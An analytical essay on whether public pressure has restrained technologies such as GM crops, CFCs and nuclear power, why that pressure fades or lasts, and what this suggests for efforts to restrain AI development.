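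The best record of changing opinion is the Eurobarometer, a survey the European Commission runs in every member state. *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2005* (Gaskell, Allansdottir and colleagues, 2006) reports that opposition to GM food rose from 33% to 53% in Britain and from 46% to 65% in France between 1996 and 1999. Some accounts give 51% for Britain in 1999.

These percentages leave out about half of the people surveyed. The researchers asked whether GM food was useful, risky, morally acceptable and worth encouraging, and counted only people whose four answers fitted one of three common patterns. Across the EU, opponents rose from 39% to 53% of this "decided public", but only from 20% to 24% of everyone surveyed. Supporters fell from 32% to 21% of everyone surveyed. GM food lost more supporters than it gained opponents, and most people had no consistent view even at the height of the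 controversy. Ipsos' *GM Food*, a British poll from 2003, found that 36% opposed GM food, 13% supported it and 39% did neither. A government that blocked GM crops would please a committed minority and disappoint very few people.

### How supermarkets and governments responded

Friends of the Earth pressed supermarkets to remove GM ingredients from their shelves. Iceland, a small British chain whose chief executive belonged to Greenpeace, agreed in March 1998. Marks & Spencer did the same a year later. *Exploring the GMO narrative through labeling* describes how Sainsbury's, Safeway and Tesco then followed.

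Gaskell thinks the chains dropped GM ingredients mostly to protect their competitive position, not because they had concluded that the food was unsafe. They gave up little, because they could buy non-GM soya instead, and a chain that kept GM ingredients might lose customers to rivals that had dropped them. The withdrawal of GM ingredients then seemed to confirm people's fears. In Gaskell's focus groups, people said that they had been "eating these unsafe things for years and nobody told us".

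Some governments had acted earlier. In December 1996 the European Commission announced that it would approve an insect-resistant maize, although France had been the only member state prepared to vote for it. Within months, Austria, Luxembourg and Italy banned the maize under a clause that let a country suspend an approved product it considered risky. Italy soon lifted its ban. Just Food, a trade publication, lists Austria, Luxembourg, Italy, France, Germany and Greece as countries that eventually banned crops the EU had approved.

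#### When did the halt begin and end?

Accounts differ on the dates of the EU-wide halt in GM approvals because the halt was never formally adopted. The EU approved its last GM products before the halt in April 1998. The United States, in its complaint to the World Trade Organization (WTO), dated the halt from October of that year. On 25 June 1999 France, Italy, Greece, Denmark and Luxembourg declared that they would suspend new approvals until the EU had stricter rules. Howse and Horn (2009), in *European Communities*, describe the halt as a political decision to wait for those rules.

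The WTO's judges ruled in 2006 that the EU had a general moratorium on approving biotech products from June 1999 to August 2003. The EU had told them that no moratorium existed. *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, a summary by the US trade office (USTR), explains that the WTO set up the panel of judges in August 2003, so that date marks the end of the period they examined, not the end of the moratorium.

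Approvals resumed on 19 May 2004, when the European Commission authorised imports of canned GM sweet corn (*Commission authorises import of canned GM-sweet corn under new strict labelling conditions*, 2004). The approval, which did not cover cultivation, was the first for a GM food since April 1998, just over six years earlier, according to CORDIS's *Commission give the green light to GM crop*. The large supermarkets did not cause the halt, since they withdrew GM ingredients about a year after the last approvals, but they probably made it harder for governments to start approving GM foods again.

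The halt led companies to cut back GM research in Europe. By 2003, field trials of GM organisms in the EU had fallen by 76%, and 61% of private biotech companies had cancelled GM research projects, according to CORDIS's *Sceptical public leads biotech companies to turn their backs on EU*. In recent years, European farmers have still grown only about 100,000 hectares of GM crops, compared with more than 70 million in the United States. But GM products remained in Europe because farmers kept feeding imported GM maize and soya to their animals.

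### Why the opponents of GM crops succeeded

Under the EU's rules, opponents who failed to persuade the British government could still persuade the Austrian one, and a few governments could block an approval that most of the others wanted. In 1999 the fifteen member states had 87 votes, allocated roughly by population. An approval needed 62, so 26 were enough to block it, and the five governments that signed the June declaration had 30. The Commission could still have approved crops when governments deadlocked, as it had with the maize in 1996, but for years it chose not to. InforMEA, a United Nations database of environmental law, therefore attributes the halt to the five governments, the Commission or both.

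Opponents of GM crops also had allies in office, as Green parties shared power in Italy, France and Germany by the end of 1998. Even so, a French government that included the Greens allowed farmers to plant GM maize in November 1997, and Greenpeace and another group had to go to court to get the permission suspended the following year. France had once been the only country ready to vote for the maize, but by June 1999 it was helping to lead the resistance to new approvals.

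The weak benefit to consumers may have mattered most. The first GM crops helped farmers control weeds and insects, but shoppers saw little benefit for themselves. People were much more tolerant when they expected a benefit. In 1999, among people who had made up their minds, 87% supported using modified bacteria to make medicines, even though more than half of those supporters thought it risky. Only 47% supported GM food.

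Scientific evidence did little to cause the halt. In August 1998 the researcher Árpád Pusztai said on British television that GM potatoes had harmed rats, but the Royal Society later judged the study flawed. Zhang and Dafoe (2020), in *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, note a scientific consensus that GM foods are safe to eat. They find it a compelling explanation that people opposed the foods because they distrusted the institutions producing and regulating them. The WTO panel found that none of the national bans it examined was based on an adequate risk assessment. The campaign is therefore good evidence that the public can change policy, but not that it will choose the right technology to restrict.

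Most powerful interests, including European biotech companies and the American government, opposed the EU's de facto moratorium on approving GM products. But European governments could give their voters what they wanted while much of the cost fell on foreign farmers, who could not vote in Europe. American industry groups put their lost exports at about $300 million a year, according to CORDIS's *WTO reiterates ruling against EU's defacto GM moratorium*.

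### CFCs and the ozone layer

Manufacturers used gases called chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine that destroys ozone. The ozone layer blocks much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

Environmental groups publicised the theory, and many Americans stopped buying aerosol sprays. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it would stop using CFCs. The United States then banned them in most spray cans from 1978. Consumers could switch easily because pumps, roll-ons and other propellants did the same job at little extra cost. Manufacturers kept using CFCs in refrigerators and foam, where they were harder to replace.

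Public pressure explains less of what happened next. In 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring. Two years later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Scientists in American government agencies had pushed for a strong treaty, and the United States had an unusually clear interest in one. By one estimate, carrying out the protocol alone would have brought the country $3.5 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer, at a cost of $21 billion.

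DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had also come to support international limits. It was well placed to sell substitutes, and a treaty would create a market for them. Officials do not need much public anger to get a regulated company's agreement when it can profit from the replacement.

Consumers helped again before governments tightened the Montreal Protocol in 1990. Friends of the Earth ran a boycott of CFC products that was particularly successful in Britain, where the aerosol industry dropped its opposition to regulation. But by then the industry could see that stricter regulation was coming, so the boycott may only have led it to change its position sooner.

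### Nuclear power in Germany and the United States

German opponents of nuclear power spent decades turning protest into political power. In 1975 thousands of people occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, in the south-west, and the authorities eventually abandoned it. Activists from the movement helped found the Green party in 1980. In 2000 a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens agreed to phase out nuclear power, but Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010. The extension was worth about €73 billion in extra profits to energy companies.

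Merkel reversed her position on nuclear power after the Fukushima accident in March 2011. Within days, as huge crowds protested, the government shut Germany's oldest reactors for three months. Later that month, the Greens won enough votes in Baden-Württemberg to lead a state government for the first time. In June, parliament voted by a large majority to phase out nuclear power completely.

Germany decided to close its nuclear reactors after the Fukushima accident, although Bavaria faced little risk of a tsunami like the one that caused it. France kept its reactors, and the two countries differed partly because the German anti-nuclear movement already had a party, a plan and voters whom Merkel feared losing. Cost cannot explain Germany's decision, since the reactors were already built and profitable. The government later agreed to pay energy companies about €2.4 billion in compensation. Germany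 closed its last three reactors in April 2023, only a few months later than planned, even though Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made energy scarce and expensive.

In the United States, money did more than public pressure to end reactor building. Utilities had already lost interest in new reactors before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, because electricity demand was growing more slowly than they had expected, interest rates were high, and construction costs had soared. They later cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978. The accident, which people often blame for the end of reactor building, frightened the public and led to stricter safety rules.

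The effects of protest and cost are hard to separate completely, because opponents can raise costs by causing delays. On Long Island, a utility spent about $6 billion on the Shoreham plant, which never opened commercially. Federal rules required a workable evacuation plan, and local officials had refused to help prepare one. Opponents could make one plant unusable through a county government, without persuading Congress to ban nuclear power. Congress never banned it, and two new reactors opened in Georgia in 2023 and 2024, years late and far over budget.

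### The nuclear freeze movement

In 1980 the American arms control researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Hundreds of thousands of people marched for the proposal in New York in June 1982. It was simple enough to put on a ballot, and voters in nine states approved it that year. The House of Representatives passed a non-binding resolution in favour in 1983.

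President Reagan at first suggested that the Soviet Union was manipulating antinuclear protesters, but he later told opponents of nuclear war, "I'm with you". In 1983 he told the secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, it might be worth meeting the Soviet leader to propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. This is good evidence that the movement had got his attention.

The nuclear freeze movement did not get a freeze. The United States put new missiles in Europe in late 1983, and Reagan won 49 states the next year against an opponent who supported the freeze. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to eliminate a whole class of missiles, and in 1991 to cut their long-range weapons. Protest probably made it easier for Reagan to negotiate, but the treaties also needed a willing Soviet leader. Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, wanted to reduce military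 spending and improve relations with the West. Reagan also disliked nuclear weapons independently of the protests.

### How much did protest contribute?

The researcher Charlie Harrison has tried to quantify the influence of protest, defined broadly to include public advocacy. Each estimate is the probability of an outcome with protests minus its probability without them. An effect of 40 percentage points could mean, for example, that protest raised the chance of a ban from 30% to 70%.

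| Outcome | Harrison's estimate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Halt in European approvals of GM crops | 30 to 50 |
| National bans on CFCs in the late 1970s | 5 to 25 |
| Stricter international limits on CFCs from 1990 | 1 to 10 |
| Germany's nuclear phase-out | 10 to 30 |
| Reagan's move towards the freeze movement | 20 to 40 |
| The arms treaties that followed | 5 to 15 |

These are one author's judgements, mostly from very brief case studies. Harrison spent 70 to 80 hours on GM crops and surveyed six historians, but spent only two to four hours on each of the other cases. Harrison also discloses having taken part in AI protests. The original definition assumed that each outcome was certain once people had protested, which would overstate the protests' influence. Harrison corrected it after a reader pointed this out. No data can show what Europe would have done without the campaign against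 GM crops, so even an expert who studied the question for years would have to guess.

The ranges overlap too much to rank the campaigns precisely, but Harrison gives protest less credit for international agreements than for the national decisions that came before them. This pattern is plausible because a campaign may be able to pressure one government into acting, but a treaty needs other governments to agree, including some that the protesters cannot influence.

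Harrison's list also includes SCoPEx, a Harvard project to study whether particles in the upper atmosphere could cool the planet. In 2021 Swedish environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents an Indigenous people, objected to a test flight over northern Sweden, and the project's advisers put the flight on hold within weeks. Harrison estimates that public pressure raised the chance of cancellation by 30 to 60 percentage points. The flight would have released no particles and earned no money, so the organisers lost much less by giving it up than a company would by abandoning a product.

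### What the cases have in common

| Case | Visible harm | Substitutes | Allies | Decision points | Strategic value to states | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GM crops in Europe | None from GM food, but a recent food scandal | Ordinary crops | Green parties in government | Many: national governments, courts, supermarkets | Low | No food approvals for six years, and little cultivation since |
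| CFCs | A theory in 1974, an ozone hole in 1985 | Easy for sprays, harder for refrigerators | Government scientists, later DuPont | Few: national regulators, then a treaty | Low | US spray-can ban, then an international phase-out |
| Nuclear power in Germany | Accidents abroad | Coal, gas and renewables | Greens and Social Democrats | Several: state and federal governments, courts | Moderate | All reactors closed by 2023 |
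| Nuclear power in the US | Three Mile Island | Coal and gas | Some state and local officials | Many: federal, state and local | Moderate | No ban, but a long break in building, mostly because of cost |
| Nuclear freeze | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | None that either side trusted | Many Democrats in Congress | Few: American and Soviet leaders | Very high | No freeze, but later treaties |

Visible harm was neither necessary nor sufficient for a campaign to succeed. The nuclear freeze movement could point to two destroyed cities and did not get what it asked for, whereas opponents of GM food succeeded without being able to point to a single proven victim. Substitutes seem more important, since every case that ended in a ban or a near-ban involved something that people could replace at a price they would accept.

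Protest can win concessions even when a technology has high strategic value, although a complete victory is less likely. In Kazakhstan, then part of the Soviet Union, a movement led by the poet Olzhas Suleimenov forced the authorities to cancel 11 of the 18 nuclear tests they had planned for 1989. The test site closed two years later. The protesters could stop tests on their own land more easily than they could have changed Soviet nuclear strategy.

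Five cases cannot show which of these conditions matters most, because several usually occurred together. GM crops in Europe, for instance, had little strategic value, cheap substitutes and many decision points. It is unclear whether the campaign against them would have succeeded if any one of these had been missing.

### Would the same pressure work on AI?

AI is much more useful to consumers than GM food was. Someone who pays $20 a month for ChatGPT presumably thinks it is worth at least that much. A politician who took chatbots away would upset far more people than one who kept GM soya out of biscuits. But many people would find it easier to accept a limit on training more capable models, because they would keep today's models and lose only improvements they have not yet seen.

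Data centres are more like GM crops, because most of the benefits go to people who live elsewhere. This helps explain why a public that makes heavy use of chatbots voted against data centres in almost every local ballot measure in November 2026.

Those voters had many decision points, as opponents of GM crops did. Having many decision points helps opponents when a project needs every permission, but it helps developers when one permission is enough. Suppose a reactor needs permission from five bodies, and each independently has a 20% chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Now suppose a developer can build a data centre in any of ten towns, and each independently has a 70% chance of refusing. The chance that all ten refuse is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. In reality, towns copy each other and few sites have enough power, so the developer's position is worse than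 this example suggests.

Software is even harder to keep out of one place than a building. When Italy's privacy regulator had ChatGPT blocked in the spring of 2023, downloads of VPNs, which can hide a user's location, rose by 400%. But the block did lead OpenAI to add privacy information and age checks, and the service returned within about a month. A single country may therefore be able to improve a product even if it can't stop its people from using it.

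Unlike GM crops and CFCs, AI also has military value. The Pentagon fought Anthropic over the terms for using Claude, and American officials worry about China. A president who fears losing a race will be reluctant to slow down in response to protests at home. Reagan was reluctant until the Soviet Union had a leader ready to make a deal. The military is also a steady buyer. Google's staff got the company out of Project Maven, but the Pentagon found other suppliers.

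The comparison with nuclear weapons also has limits. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Researchers often object that AI has uses throughout the economy, that private companies lead its development, and that inspectors can count warheads more easily than they can check software. Governments also don't agree on AI's dangers as they did on the bomb's after Hiroshima. Hatz thinks the comparison can still be useful, because finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself instructive.

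Controlling physical materials may work for AI as well as for nuclear weapons. Building a bomb takes uranium or plutonium, and training a frontier model takes large numbers of advanced chips, which only a few companies can make. Those companies and the governments that regulate them can decide who gets the chips, and a developer cannot avoid them by moving to another town. But once somebody publishes a trained model's weights, others can copy the model without buying the chips that trained it, which has no equivalent for nuclear weapons.

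Some of Harrison's comparison with AI is out of date. In 2023, Harrison thought that a lack of political allies was the main obstacle to an AI pause, and that biotech companies had probably spent more on lobbying than AI companies were spending. Campaigners have gained allies since then. By December 2026, Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI, although none would impose a general pause. The AI companies they oppose have also become much richer. Worldwide sales of GM seed were about $2.3 billion in 1999, while OpenAI alone was aiming for about $30 billion in revenue in 2026.

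### The problem of choosing cases

These cases are all famous, and most ended in some kind of restriction, which can make protest look more effective than it is. Suppose people campaign against twenty technologies and win four times. A researcher who studies only the four winners may find that all had allies in government, and conclude that allies decide the outcome. But if twelve of the sixteen losers also had allies, campaigns with allies won only a quarter of the time. A better study would start with a list of campaigns drawn up before anyone knew how they ended.

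Hindsight can also make protest look less effective than it was. Once a technology has been abandoned, people tend to remember it as a bad idea that would have failed anyway. In 1971 the US Senate stopped funding the Boeing 2707, a supersonic airliner, after more than 30 environmental, labour and consumer groups lobbied against it. The project also had severe technical problems and rising costs, which make it easy to dismiss the lobbying as irrelevant. If Boeing had solved those problems, supersonic travel might now seem inevitable. People could make the same mistake about an abandoned kind of AI, since they wouldn't know what it might have become.

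Comparisons with other countries can help correct for hindsight. Britain and France built a supersonic airliner, Concorde, which never recovered its development costs, so the Boeing 2707 may well have been a poor investment. By contrast, American farmers planted GM crops on a vast scale, which shows that the crops were commercially viable and that Europe gave up something it could have had. France's experience likewise shows that Germany could have kept its reactors. The GM and German nuclear cases are therefore better evidence of what public pressure can do than the supersonic airliner, because both technologies kept succeeding where opponents had less influence.

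## Why does public pressure fade, and what makes it last?

European governments were still restricting GM crops a quarter of a century after BSE and Dolly the sheep were in the news. The surge in ChatGPT deletions lasted only days, and Google dropped its weapons pledge less than seven years after making it. People felt strongly in all three cases, so the initial strength of feeling can't explain why the effects lasted so much longer for GM crops.

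### Downs's issue-attention cycle

The economist Anthony Downs gave the best-known account of how the public loses interest. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (Downs, 1972), he divided American attention to domestic problems into five stages.

1. A harmful condition exists and some experts are alarmed, but most people have not noticed. Downs thought that conditions were usually worse at this point than later, when the public took an interest.
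2. A dramatic event alarms people. They also become confident that the country can solve the problem quickly.
3. People gradually realise what a solution would cost. It may require sacrifices from large groups who benefit from the present arrangement. Smog, for example, came partly from cars that millions of Americans wanted to keep driving.
4. Interest declines. Some people are discouraged, some avoid thinking about the problem, and others are bored. By then, another issue has usually reached the second stage.
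5. The problem gets only occasional attention, but the agencies and programmes that the government set up earlier usually survive.

Downs thought that only some problems go through this cycle, and that they tend to meet three conditions: only a minority suffers badly (usually less than 15% of the population), the arrangements that cause the suffering benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and the problem is not, or is no longer, exciting in itself. For example, television showed city riots every night in the 1960s, and interest in their causes fell once the riots stopped.

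AI meets Downs's first condition for now, that the problem seriously harms only a minority, because few people have lost a child or a job to AI or live beside a data centre. It clearly meets the second, that many people benefit from whatever causes the problem, since hundreds of millions use chatbots. It does not yet meet the third, that the problem is no longer exciting, because new models and incidents keep AI in the news. If AI began to threaten most people's incomes, it would stop meeting the first condition as well, and Downs's argument would give little reason to expect attention to fade.

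Different parts of the AI debate are also at different stages. The campaign against data centres looked like the second stage in November 2026, when voters were alarmed and a ban seemed to solve the problem. The third stage may come when a town that banned a data centre finds that the developer has moved to the next county and is drawing on the same regional grid. The town's electricity prices would rise anyway, and it would have lost the tax revenue. For most people, extinction risk has hardly left the first stage.

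Downs relied on his own observation and did not measure attention. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested part of the theory by counting 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 on which the US government created, replaced or abolished a federal organisation. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade, and the peaks came during or just after the period of greatest public concern. In five areas they compared, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak than before it.

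This only roughly supports Downs's claim that a problem does not sink back into obscurity. The last "decade" in the data ends in mid-1982, and after adjusting for that, transport averaged about 2.2 changes a year before the peak and 1.8 after it. A reorganised office may also do no more than the old one did. Downs's own example of a survivor was the Office of Economic Opportunity. Within ten years of his article, Congress had replaced the office and then abolished its successor, but Head Start, the preschool programme the office had launched, still exists.

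Attention can also come back. Hulme, in *Has the latest climate change issue-attention cycle peaked?*, lists four surges of media interest in climate change, in 1989–91, 2006–09, 2015–16 and 2019–21. The last three coincided with major United Nations climate conferences. Unlike accidents, these conferences are scheduled, so campaigners can prepare for them as they can for elections.

### How quickly did the Goya boycott fade?

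In July 2020 Robert Unanue, chief executive of the food company Goya, praised President Trump at the White House. Many of Goya's customers are Latino, and prominent Latino figures called for a boycott. Trump's supporters responded with a "buycott", a campaign to buy more. The boycott got far more coverage. According to Kellogg Insight's *How Much Do Boycotts Affect a Company's Bottom Line?* (2023), only 18 of the more than 1,500 stories with Goya in the headline mentioned the buycott.

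*Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism* (Liaukonytė, Tuchman and Zhu, 2022) found that Goya's sales rose by 22% in the two weeks after Unanue's remarks, and by 56.4% in heavily Republican counties. The overall increase had vanished within three weeks. A 22% rise for two weeks adds less than 1% to a year's sales. The study used records of what 33,486 households bought in 2019 and 2020, matched each household to its county's presidential vote, and allowed for prices, holidays, season and the pandemic's extra demand for groceries.

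Latino customers did not buy less. SciTechDaily reports a modest boycott effect that lasted up to eight weeks in heavily Democratic counties, so the boycotters were fewer than the buycotters but continued for longer. Social media alone would have given a wrong impression of both the direction and the size of the effect.

Part of the explanation is that only 7% of American households regularly bought Goya products and could stop, while any shopper could start. The publicity may also have worked as free advertising, so some new buyers may not have been making a political point. Goya is also an unusual case because its chief executive offended the company's core customers and had no outside shareholders to answer to. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users has more people who can leave it, but they may be just as attached to it as regular Goya buyers are to Goya.

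### What did Facebook's users do after Cambridge Analytica?

In March 2018 newspapers revealed that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. The data came from a personality quiz that about 270,000 people had taken, which also collected their friends' information. Facebook's share price fell 7% on the next trading day after the news, and a campaign to delete Facebook spread online.

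After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, Facebook users changed some habits but mostly kept their accounts. When Pew Research Center surveyed American users about two months later, 54% said they had adjusted their privacy settings in the past year, 42% had taken a break of several weeks or more, and 26% had deleted the app from their phone. Most of that year came before the scandal, so these figures overstate the reaction to it. The Guardian's *Facebook Usage Falling After Privacy Scandals, Data Suggests* reported data from the analytics firm Mixpanel showing that likes, shares and posts had fallen by almost 20% since April 2018. They fell by more than 10% in the first month, partly recovered over the summer, and then fell again. The second fall came months after the scandal broke, so it may have had other causes. Facebook said that other measures of use were growing, and its revenue rose by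 37% in 2018.

Facebook's notices to users let researchers measure how long the anger lasted. *Reactions by Actual Data Breach Victims over Time* describes two surveys of 380 American users in April 2018, one just before Facebook told people whether the quiz had exposed their data and one about two weeks after. Users whose data had been exposed lost more trust than those whose data had not, felt more violated and became less inclined to keep using Facebook, though the differences were small. In a third survey six months later, the differences had disappeared.

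This does not show that Facebook had regained everyone's trust. The first survey took place three weeks after the news broke, when people may already have been angry, and the researchers measured only the extra effect of learning that one was a victim. Only 183 people answered the third survey, so a small difference would be easy to miss. The surveys also measured attitudes and intentions, not what people did on the site.

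The researchers then ran an experiment with 653 people and an imaginary social network. Some participants felt uncomfortable about staying with a network that had exposed their data, but would have had to give up too much to leave. They came to think better of the network, which eased the discomfort. But most of the recovery in attitudes over time came from people who had never felt this conflict. Anger can therefore fade even in users who have no such discomfort to ease.

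### Why people stop

Unrelated news can draw attention away from an issue. In a 2007 study of about 5,000 natural disasters, the economists Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg found that the United States was less likely to send relief when a disaster coincided with a major news event such as the Olympic Games. The Games don't change how much help victims need, so this is good evidence that competing news affects what governments do. An AI company that publishes bad news on the day of an election result similarly attracts less attention to it.

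Concessions can divide a campaign. After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, Facebook presented the problem as too little transparency and user control, according to *Performing Platform Governance*. Facebook then updated its privacy settings. The update could satisfy users who mainly wanted more privacy, but it gave very little to critics who objected to Facebook collecting the data at all. OpenAI's amended Pentagon contract may have had the same effect on users who cared about surveillance but not about weapons. The people who remain in a campaign after a concession are fewer and want more, so the company has less reason to satisfy them.

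A boycott of a useful product also becomes harder to keep up. Most of the satisfaction of protesting comes on the first day, but the inconvenience returns whenever the person would have used the product. Goya's regular customers had no equal substitute for its Adobo seasoning, and people who left Facebook could not take their friends with them. A chatbot is easier to replace. Someone who switches from ChatGPT to Claude gives up little and would need to make an effort to switch back, so the change can outlast the anger that caused it. This may be why Claude kept a good part of the audience it gained in March 2026.

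Campaigns need money and organisers as well as supporters. Black residents of Montgomery, Alabama, boycotted the city's segregated buses for 381 days in 1955 and 1956, although many of them had no other way to get to work. Their organisers ran a car pool of about 300 vehicles and paid for it with donations from around the country. The boycott ended when the Supreme Court's ruling against bus segregation took effect. Without the car pool, it might have collapsed before then. Volunteers who run an online boycott in their spare time would find it hard to outlast a company with billions of dollars.

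Gradual harms often lack a single event for people to get angry about. Less than two months after the Cambridge Analytica story broke, an analyst quoted by Firstpost said he had yet to read of a single person harmed by the breach. "Nobody's outraged on a visceral level," he said. If people slowly come to rely on AI for their opinions, or each new model is slightly more dangerous than the last, no single step may seem worth protesting. Repeated scandals can also dull public anger. Researchers use the term "breach fatigue" for the resignation people feel after too many data breaches.

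### Turning pressure into something permanent

In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook $5 billion over its handling of users' data, which the commission found had broken a legally binding order. Facebook had accepted the order in 2012, after earlier complaints about privacy. Few people in 2018 remembered the order, but it still gave the commission the power to impose the fine.

This is an example of lock-in, in which temporary pressure creates a constraint that remains after the pressure fades. Campaigners must mobilise people to get a company to change, but once the change is locked in, the company has to persuade somebody to release it from the constraint. It may well succeed, because when the public stops watching, the issue returns to the quiet politics in which Culpepper found that business usually wins.

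A statute stays in force until legislators change it, and repealing a federal law usually requires the approval of both houses of Congress and the president. But legislators can postpone or narrow a law. Colorado passed a broad AI law in May 2024, and in August 2025 its legislature delayed it by five months, before any of it had taken effect. EU lawmakers have delayed and slimmed down parts of their AI Act. Congress could override state laws altogether.

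California voters made the state's privacy protections harder to weaken. In June 2018, legislators passed a privacy law within a week to keep a stricter measure off the ballot. In 2020, voters approved a second law that created a privacy agency, gave it at least $10 million a year, and limited legislators to amendments that further the law's purpose.

Regulators employ people to work on an issue even when nobody else is interested, but budget cuts can weaken them. Congress created the Consumer Product Safety Commission in 1972, and its staff fell from nearly 1,000 in 1980 to about 400 by 2007. That year, companies recalled millions of toys, many of them because of lead paint, and in 2008 Congress gave the commission more money and stronger powers. The agency had become too small to do its job well, but legislators did not have to create a new one when attention returned. Protecting a regulator's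 budget helps only up to a point. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve so that it does not depend on yearly votes in Congress. In July 2025 Congress nearly halved the maximum it could draw, in the same budget law from which the Senate had removed the proposed ban on state AI rules.

Laws that require companies to disclose information can give the public a new reason to pay attention every year. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Two years later Congress required American factories to report the toxic chemicals they released, which let residents and journalists compare factories. In 2006 the Environmental Protection Agency weakened this requirement by allowing more factories to file a shorter form with less detail, and Congress reversed the change in 2009. Changing what a form has to contain could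 weaken California's disclosure rules for frontier AI just as quietly.

A right to sue lets one injured person with a lawyer act against a company even without a public movement or a willing official. Illinois passed a law in 2008 that lets people claim $1,000 or more from a company that collects their fingerprints or face scans without consent. The law attracted little notice for years, but Facebook later paid $650 million to settle a case under it. In 2022, Clearview AI agreed to stop selling access to its database of faces to most private companies nationwide, which was more than researchers, employees and protesters had won from it. Legislatures and courts can weaken a right to sue. In 2024, after a court ruling had exposed companies to separate damages for every scan, Illinois legislators limited each person to a single award. In 2011, the US Supreme Court let companies use arbitration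 clauses to block customers' class actions.

Organisations that survive a campaign preserve its expertise and its lists of supporters. The nuclear freeze campaign shrank after Reagan's re-election and merged with an older peace group in 1987. The merged group, now Peace Action, still exists, though it has never drawn crowds like those of 1982. Such groups depend on donors, who may lose interest when the public does, and some may ask for less to keep their access to officials. But a group with a paid analyst is much more likely than a million past petition signers to object when a company proposes a small change to a reporting form.

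### Could pressure come too late?

The public has had several chances to respond to climate change, but Barnett argues in *The Closing Window* (2026) that governments may not get repeated chances to restrain advanced AI. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants an international halt to the development of more powerful AI.

The paper starts from a plan for restraint in which governments would ban training runs above a set amount of computing power, gather AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips, restrict research that undermines the ban, and let rival states check their compliance. Barnett then lists 15 developments that could make the plan harder to carry out, and rates five almost impossible to reverse, six difficult to reverse and four reversible.

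Continued progress in algorithms is one of the five. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today. Developers could train its equivalent with about 410 chips after five years at the slowest rate, or about 28 after two years at the fastest. Inspectors can find 100,000 chips in one place much more easily than 28. Another of the five is a new and more efficient way of building AI. The other three are the development of a catastrophically dangerous model, its release, and the release of a model that can copy itself and run without people. After any of these three, nobody can prove that every copy of the model is gone.

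AI companies' growing power plays a smaller part in Barnett's argument. Barnett expects companies to lobby against restraint and perhaps to use their own systems to persuade the public, but thinks this influence can be reversed. Society's dependence on AI is harder to undo. As businesses, armies and households come to rely on AI, they would lose more if its development stopped, and many people may come to oppose restraint. Barnett acknowledges that job losses and misuse could instead lead people to support it.

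Companies could still do lasting damage with temporary influence. If lobbying delays a law for three years, nobody can recall a dangerous model published in the meantime, even if the companies later lose their influence. Downs's cycle makes this worse, because legislators who wait for the next surge of public attention may act only after the harm is permanent.

The ratings are Barnett's judgements, not measurements, and the paper acknowledges that nobody can identify the points of no return in advance. It also covers only one demanding kind of restraint. Rules on liability, child safety or electricity bills would still be possible after chips had spread. Governments also still had some power in 2026, when a letter from the Commerce Department got Fable 5 switched off within hours. But that model ran on Anthropic's own systems, and the letter would have achieved very little if Anthropic had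 published the weights.

The measures Barnett recommends would not restrain anything yet. They include tracking existing chips, keeping chip production concentrated in a few places, developing ways to monitor chips, and making companies report their models' abilities. Someone who doubts that AI is catastrophically dangerous could support several of them as a modest precaution, although tracking chips would give governments more power to watch legitimate users.

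### If companies and states needed people less

While Barnett worries about people depending on AI, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine worry that companies and governments will stop needing people. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), they compare AI to oil. Governments that live on oil revenue need fewer productive, taxpaying citizens, so they have less reason to educate or listen to them. If AI did most of the work, companies and governments might also have less reason to educate people or listen to them.

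In the worked example of the decision rule, refusing the critics' demand cost the company $73 million, including $10 million from losing staff and investors, while conceding cost $60 million. Without that $10 million loss, the company would still concede, but only narrowly. If businesses also came to provide four-fifths of its subscription profit, refusing would cost only $24.6 million. Critics would then have to rely almost entirely on political pressure, and would need to raise the chance of the new law by about 17 percentage points, instead of five, to make the company concede.

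It is less clear whether governments would also stop listening. Political scientists disagree about whether oil makes countries less democratic. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil-exporting countries tended to be less democratic, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over time in a 2011 study and found that oil did not generally make them so. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. People can also have political power without working. Pensioners vote in large numbers, and politicians are afraid to cut their pensions.

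Votes protect people only while governments hold fair elections and obey the results. Officials who want to ignore an election need soldiers, police and clerks to cooperate, and those people can refuse, whereas machines doing the same jobs might not. The argument is therefore most convincing for strikes, staff protests and the refusal of orders, and weaker for elections in countries with strong courts and parties. It is also a forecast, and in 2026 AI companies were still competing for scarce researchers and had become more dependent on the people who live where they want to build.

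### When to expect pressure to fade or persist

Pressure should be expected to fade when:

- Taking part means repeatedly giving up something that has no good substitute. Goya's Latino customers kept buying, and most Facebook users kept their accounts.
- The harm is hard to connect to anyone in particular. Facebook's victims were no angrier than other users after six months.
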